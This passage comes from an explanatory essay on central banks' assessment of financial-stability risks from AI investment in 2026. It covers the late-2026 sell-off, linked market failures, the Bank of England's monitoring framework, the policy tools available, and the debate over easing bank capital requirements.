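AI therefore looks like the main cause of the sell-off, and Nvidia's leadership crisis the main cause of the worst week of the sell-off. High interest rates had made the industry more vulnerable by making it more expensive to borrow for data centres, but there is little sign that they set off the fall. Prices recovered quickly, and the market had its strongest week in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). By 1 December AI shares were rising again, while worries about interest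 rates held back other companies (Choe, 2026, *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*).

Morningstar reported that Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a week and that hedge funds added to the fall by cutting their borrowing, but that other markets were little affected. The episode therefore did not show how the links would work in a crisis.

### Why linked vulnerabilities are more likely to fail together

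In November, the Bank of England stressed the danger of several vulnerabilities causing losses at once. Estimating each risk separately can badly understate the chance of this happening.

Suppose a crash in AI shares, a breakdown in a government bond market and a wave of defaults in private credit each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of all three happening that year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

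Now suppose the failures share a cause, such as a sharp rise in real interest rates. One year in five is a bad year, in which each failure has a 40% chance of happening. In the other four years, each has a 2.5% chance. The average chance of each failure is still 10% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%).

| Failures in the year | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| One | 24.3% | 14.3% |
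| Two | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The linked system has more quiet years than the unlinked one, so its record can look better, but all three markets are about 13 times as likely to fail together. If banks and funds can absorb the losses from one failure but not from two, the chance of a crisis rises from 2.8% to 7.2%. Specialists who each study one market would miss this increase, because each market's own chance of failure is still 10%. A crash in AI shares is also a warning about the other markets. Once it has happened, the chance of a breakdown in the bond market in the same year is about 33%.

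This example includes only a shared cause. Contagion would make joint failures even more likely, for example if hedge funds sold bonds to cover their losses on AI shares. Other links would make them less likely. A collapse in AI investment would reduce the demand for capital, which could lower real interest rates and help governments and other borrowers. On 25 November Treasury yields fell while AI shares retreated, despite a new report that added to worries about inflation. One day is weak evidence, but a committee can track the pattern. If yields keep falling when AI shares fall, government bonds are still cushioning investors' losses, but if yields start to rise on those days, the 2.8% estimate is much too low.

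## Reaching a judgement and deciding what to do

By November 2026, forward price-earnings ratios, credit spreads and banks' capital looked reassuring, while CAPE, AI companies' commitments and hedge fund leverage did not. No formula combines readings like these, so the FPC's members debate them, and the law requires the chair to seek a consensus before holding a vote.

It helps to separate how likely a crash is from how much damage it would do. At a parliamentary hearing on 14 July 2026, an MP asked Stephen Blyth, an external FPC member, about the threat of an AI bubble (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Blyth replied that prices assumed very optimistic future earnings but were not necessarily a bubble. He could not say whether a crash was closer than a year earlier, but he was much surer that one would do more harm, because both investors and AI companies had borrowed so much more.

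A committee can act without knowing when a crash will come. Suppose a stricter rule costs 0.3% of GDP over three years and would reduce the damage from a crisis by 3% of GDP. The rule is worth having if the chance of a crisis in those years is above 10%. Greenwood and colleagues found a 40% rate after booms in credit and asset prices, which would make the expected benefit four times the cost. At the normal rate of 7%, the rule would cost more than it could be expected to save.

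Nobody knows these numbers precisely, so committees publish their judgements in words. The Fed grades each of its four categories with terms such as "moderate", "notable" and "elevated", in increasing order of severity. The Bank of England writes a narrative and pays more attention than the Fed to how the weaknesses might combine.

### The Bank's four-factor framework

In July 2026 the Bank of England set out how the FPC will monitor AI's effects on finance. The framework has four factors: whether companies can build the infrastructure, whether markets can and will finance it, what AI can do reliably at scale, and whether businesses and individuals choose to use it. The Bank plans to follow technological developments, adoption surveys, labour market data and financial data.

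It has not published thresholds for any of the factors. The table applies its reasoning to evidence that a committee could collect.

| Factor | Would reduce concern | Would increase concern |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to build | Data centres open on time, with grid connections | Delays at sites that lenders have already funded |
| Finance | More money from share sales; simpler loans | Failed bond sales; more guarantees from suppliers |
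| Capabilities | Reliable work on longer tasks at a falling cost | Progress stalls, or each finished task costs more |
| Adoption | Customers renew contracts and spend more | Trials end without contracts; price cuts outpace usage |

A development that reduces one risk can increase another. If companies build data centres on schedule but customers arrive slowly, lenders end up with more empty buildings than if construction had been delayed. More capable AI should encourage adoption, but it can also hurt other borrowers, as it did software companies early in 2026.

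Capabilities have been the most encouraging factor. The research organisation METR measures how long a software task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a person. The Bank's July report cited an estimate of 16 hours, and in November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. For lenders, this evidence is incomplete because it leaves out what customers will pay. The Bank points out that long chains of reasoning use more computing power, which could make some applications too expensive for widespread use.

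Central banks therefore need to judge AI adoption by how much revenue it produces. At the July hearing, the MP Bobby Dean cited a JP Morgan estimate that AI would need revenue of about $650 billion a year to earn a reasonable return. With a billion paying customers, that would be about $54 a month each. Businesses could pay much of it, but a survey that counts how many firms have tried AI can't show whether they will.

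Finance changed the most between July and November. According to Morningstar, by November the Bank suspected that AI investment was pushing up interest rates, and it expected AI companies' fundraising to spread further into leveraged loans, private credit and private equity in 2027.

### Why the institutions' verdicts differ

| Institution | Main concern in autumn 2026 | Main reassurance |
|---|---|---|
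| Bank of England | AI financing makes stress more likely to spread | The UK system has been resilient |
| Federal Reserve | High valuations and record hedge fund leverage | Banks are sound; funding risks are moderate |
| ECB | Share prices rest on very ambitious earnings forecasts | Banks have little direct exposure |
| IMF | Crowded, debt-financed hedge fund trades deepen market falls | Hedge funds hold a small part of non-bank assets |

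These institutions mostly agree on the facts, but their verdicts differ partly because they have different jobs. The FPC can change the rules for British banks and must account to Parliament for its actions, so its report includes decisions. The Fed's report describes vulnerabilities and leaves policy to other announcements, and Bloomberg noted in 2025 that the report is not a forecast. In the euro area, national authorities set most of the capital buffers, and the ECB can raise them but not lower them. The IMF can only advise, and its members include countries with almost no AI companies.

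Each central bank's focus also depends on how its economy is exposed. Most of the companies and their lenders are in the United States, so the Fed examines their debts and contracts in detail. A shock would reach Britain mainly from abroad, so the Bank of England concentrates on links between markets. The ECB has to consider households and funds that own American shares through products sold in Europe.

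Central banks' wording makes their judgements look more different than they are. In December 2025 the FPC called many valuations "materially stretched", while the Fed usually calls valuation pressures "elevated". "Stretched" suggests that prices have gone beyond what profits and risks justify, while "elevated" may mean only that they are high by historical standards. Neither institution attaches a probability to its term. Readers learn more from a change in one institution's wording than from comparing the wording of two institutions.

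Even that comparison needs care, because word choices can have other causes. In its November report, the Fed attributed high share prices partly to enthusiasm for "super intelligence". The Chinese outlet Yicai pointed out that this is President Trump's preferred term for AI. An automated count of "AI" mentions would have missed the passage.

### What a central bank can do

A central bank can influence the banks it supervises, the markets it oversees and, less reliably, everyone who reads its reports, but it cannot order Alphabet to borrow less or OpenAI to rent fewer data centres.

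| Action | Who it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Investors and lenders anywhere | Nobody has to respond |
| Supervisory pressure | Banks and insurers under its authority | Funds can borrow from lenders elsewhere |
| Data collection | Regulated firms and volunteers | Private deals abroad |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Banks' lending in a chosen country | Bondholders and private funds |
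| Margin rules | Borrowers in a particular market | The same bet through another market |

**Public warnings** are easy to issue and reach firms in other countries. They work best when they give firms something specific to check, such as whether a technology company and its electricity supplier would fail together.

**Supervisory pressure** on banks can be strong. Andrew Bailey told the Treasury Committee that British supervisors raise capital requirements for banks that cannot show they manage risk properly. They also examine every "significant risk transfer", a deal in which a bank pays investors to take the losses on some of its loans and then holds less capital against them. These deals are safer when investors hand over the money in advance than when the bank relies on their promise to pay. If the investors have borrowed from another bank, some of the risk returns to the banking system.

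Data collection often depends on voluntary cooperation. Firms can choose whether to join the Bank's private markets exercise because many of the managers are based abroad. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, told MPs that every major firm it had approached agreed to take part. Bailey chairs a Financial Stability Board group that is trying to get authorities to share data on market risks across borders.

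**The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)** is extra capital that banks build up in normal times and can use when a committee lowers the requirement in a crisis. The British rate is 2% of risk-weighted assets. The bank in the scenario section has £200 billion of these assets, all in Britain, so its buffer is £4 billion.

Each bank's buffer depends on where its borrowers are. If the British rate is 2% and the American rate is zero, a British bank with 60% of its lending at home and 40% in the United States has a buffer of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0%, or 1.2%. Raising the British rate to 3% would lift the buffer to 1.8%, but the bank would need no more capital than before for a loan to a data centre in Texas. The FPC can set its own rate for British banks' lending to another country, but that rate would apply to loans to Texan supermarkets as well as data centres. It can act more precisely by raising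 capital requirements for loans to other financial companies, including hedge funds and private credit funds, though those funds could still borrow from an American bank.

**Margin rules** limit how much investors can borrow against an asset. In the repo market, this limit is set by a haircut, the gap between the bond's value and the loan as a share of the bond's value. With a haircut h, a fund can hold bonds worth at most 1/h times its own money. A 2% haircut therefore allows leverage of 50, and a 0.5% haircut allows 200. With no haircut, there is no limit. In 2025 the Bank of England published a discussion paper on setting a minimum haircut for loans against gilts.

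Blyth supported a minimum haircut at the hearing. He said that he too would have preferred no haircut when he was a trader, and he described the warning that a minimum would damage the gilt market as "a very effective lobbying argument". He thought the cost would fall on hedge funds' returns. Benjamin was more cautious, because a repo loan is usually one part of a larger trade and the Bank has to consider the cost of the whole trade.

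Bailey supported standing margins, arguing that they make sudden demands for cash smaller. Suppose a fund has borrowed against £10 billion of gilts and lenders raise the haircut to 3% when markets turn volatile. The fund must find £300 million at once if the haircut was previously zero, but only £100 million if it was already 2%.

A minimum haircut on gilts would make losses on chip shares less likely to lead to a disorderly sale of British government bonds, but it would not stop a fund from borrowing to buy those shares. In America, the Fed limits how much investors can borrow from brokers to buy shares, and it has not changed that limit since 1974. A stricter limit would affect individuals more than hedge funds, which can use swaps instead.

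### The dispute over bank capital

The Bank of England was making bank capital rules less strict while it was warning about AI (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*).

The easing came in three stages. In December 2025 the FPC lowered its benchmark for banks' Tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure than CET1, from around 14% of risk-weighted assets to around 13%. In July 2026 it proposed lowering large banks' required leverage ratio by around 0.2 percentage points. This is the ratio of capital to total exposures, without adjusting for risk. On 26 November it completed the review with proposals that would cut Tier 1 requirements by around half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

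HM Treasury had told the FPC in an October letter that it expected further proposals, particularly where requirements overlap for lending within Britain. Reuters reported that the lobby group UK Finance had suggested changes it thought could release about £250 billion, even if banks returned half of the freed capital to shareholders. The Bank estimates that its own reforms could add £175 billion of lending capacity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026).

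#### The Bank's reasons

Part of the July package corrects a mistake from 2019, when the FPC raised the normal CCyB rate from 1% to 2%. It lowered other risk-weighted requirements to compensate but didn't adjust the leverage ratio, so that requirement rose unintentionally. Banks that lend mostly within Britain were affected most. Blyth said the whole committee agreed on fixing it.

The Bank also wants banks to be able to use more of the capital they hold. Banks tend to keep capital above the legal requirement because they doubt supervisors will let them dip into their buffers. If the authorities formally lower a buffer in a crisis, banks have less reason to protect their ratios by cutting lending. The November package keeps the CCyB at 2%, and the Bank warned that going much further would threaten stability and growth.

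On AI and hedge funds, Bailey told MPs he would rather limit market leverage through market rules than through bank capital. Randall Kroszner, another external member and a former Fed governor, agreed. He did not think a change of 0.2 percentage points would materially affect how much banks lend to leveraged investors.

#### The critics' case

Most members judged that the benefits of the July decision on leverage outweighed the drawbacks, but the decision was not unanimous. Blyth described the other view, that the package also slightly lowered requirements for banks that did not need the correction, and that these banks might use the lower requirements to finance more borrowing in markets.

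The amounts can be larger than Kroszner's answer implies. Suppose a bank has £42 billion of capital and the leverage requirement is 4.2%, so it can have exposures of up to £1,000 billion. At 4.0%, the limit is £1,050 billion. If the leverage ratio is the rule that limits its lending, as it often is for banks that make very safe loans against government bonds, the bank could lend another £50 billion to hedge funds.

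Blyth also said that academics and bank analysts who responded to the Bank's consultation had argued for more capital, while rating agencies and investors in banks did not seem to want less. The MP Chris Coghlan reminded Bailey that banks had also called for lower requirements before 2008.

The banks have the opposite complaint. John Glen, a member of the committee, relayed their claims that the effective requirement for major British banks was closer to 14.25% than 13%, and that the requirement for their American rivals was 1.9 percentage points lower. Bailey expected new international rules to bring the 14.25% figure down. Kroszner called the comparison with American banks "more of an art than a science" because accounting differs between countries.

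#### Weighing the two sides

For example, a hypothetical bank has £27 billion of Tier 1 capital, and its requirement falls by half a percentage point, from 13.5% to 13%. It then loses £4 billion.

| | No change in the rule | Bank lends more | Bank pays shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital | £27 billion | £27 billion | £26 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets | £200 billion | £208 billion | £200 billion |
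| Ratio after the loss | 11.5% | 11.1% | 11.0% |

The bank is less resilient by similar amounts in both of the last two columns, but the economy gets extra loans in only one. The regulator does not control which of these outcomes the bank chooses.

Bailey himself gave a good argument against the easing. He told MPs that banks do not have a fixed "lump of capital", because they can keep their profits and lend against them. British banks' shares were trading at about 1.7 times their net assets, a sign that the banks earned more than enough to satisfy investors. If so, they could already expand lending under the old rules. Kroszner's point can also be used against the easing, since a change too small to increase risk is probably too small to do much for growth.

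The Bank is more convincing when it says that capital requirements are set for the long term and that the CCyB is the tool for periods of unusual risk. But it has kept the CCyB at 2%, which it calls the neutral rate for times when risks are neither subdued nor elevated, while reporting that risks have risen. The best defence of this decision is that British households and companies have fairly low debts, so a higher capital requirement on lending to them would be a poor response to risks in American shares and global bond markets.

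That leaves the Bank relying mainly on market rules, and the problem is the order of events. In July Bailey acknowledged that the Bank had not yet decided what to do about market leverage. Easing the capital rules would be easier to justify if the minimum haircut, or something equally effective, were already in force.

### The record of past warnings

The ECB raised the possibility of an AI bubble on 20 November 2024, when the S&P 500 closed at about 5,917. The index had fallen 16% by early April 2025, but the cause was American tariffs. It then recovered and kept rising. On 20 November 2026, at the end of the worst week of that month's sell-off, it was still 17% above its level on the day of the ECB's warning.

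Critics say officials warn too often. Officials face much worse consequences for missing a crisis than for raising a false alarm, so they have an incentive to warn about every risk. Readers may then ignore a warning that matters.

Two years without a crash are weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose a worried committee puts the annual chance of a crash at 20%, and a reader thinks that figure and 5% are equally likely to be right. The chance of two years without a crash is 64% if the annual risk is 20%, and 90% if it is 5%. After two such years, the reader should still give the committee's figure a 41% chance of being right, down from 50%. After ten years without a crash, that would fall to 15%, so the committee can reasonably ask for patience, but not indefinitely.

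Central banks say they aim to make the financial system resilient, not to time the market. This describes their job fairly, but it can excuse any forecast, because they can cite a crisis as proof that the warning was right and calm as proof that the precautions worked. A stricter test is whether their reports identified the weaknesses that later made a shock worse.

Their record on that test is mixed. In April 2006 the IMF thought that banks' sales of credit risk to other investors had made the financial system more resilient, but many of those risks came back to the banks within two years. The Bank of England examined the leverage of pension-linked funds in 2018 and identified the problem, but the funds were still too fragile in September 2022. The July 2026 report did better, describing hedge funds' concentrated, debt-financed bets on semiconductors in the same month that Situational Awareness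 had to sell its portfolio. In November the Bank of England found that weaknesses it had already identified had amplified some market moves, with limited effects elsewhere.

### Whether reports move markets or precede stress

Benjamin Born, Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher studied more than 1,000 reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks in *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (2014). They used software to score how optimistic each one was, then measured how share prices moved afterwards. Financial stability reports had a significant and possibly lasting effect on share prices and tended to reduce volatility. Speeches and interviews had little effect in calm times but a substantial one during the financial crisis.

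The drop in volatility suggests that investors learn something from the reports, or at least become less uncertain. It also offers some comfort to officials who fear that a frank warning could start the fall they are worried about. But the data end soon after the 2008 crisis, and an average across 37 countries is weak evidence of how Nvidia's shareholders would react to a warning from the Bank of England or the European Central Bank. AI shares rose after most of the warnings of 2024 and 2025.

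*Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports* (2021), by Ricardo Correa, Keshav Garud, Juan Londono and Nathan Mislang, examines whether the tone of these reports predicts financial trouble. The study covers 30 countries from 2005 to 2017. Its index is the number of negative words minus the number of positive words, divided by the length of the report. The words are classified using a dictionary written for the purpose.

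After the index rose by one point, or one more negative word in every hundred, the probability of a banking crisis rose by 29 percentage points. That is a large effect, but most of the crises in those years were part of the same global and European episodes, so the study's 30 countries do not provide 30 independent tests. Some reports may also have become more negative because banks were already in difficulty.

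Correa and his co-authors found that developments in the banking sector drove most of the changes in the tone of financial stability reports. If AI losses begin with private credit funds, insurers or hedge funds, the tone may turn negative later than it did before the banking crises in their data.
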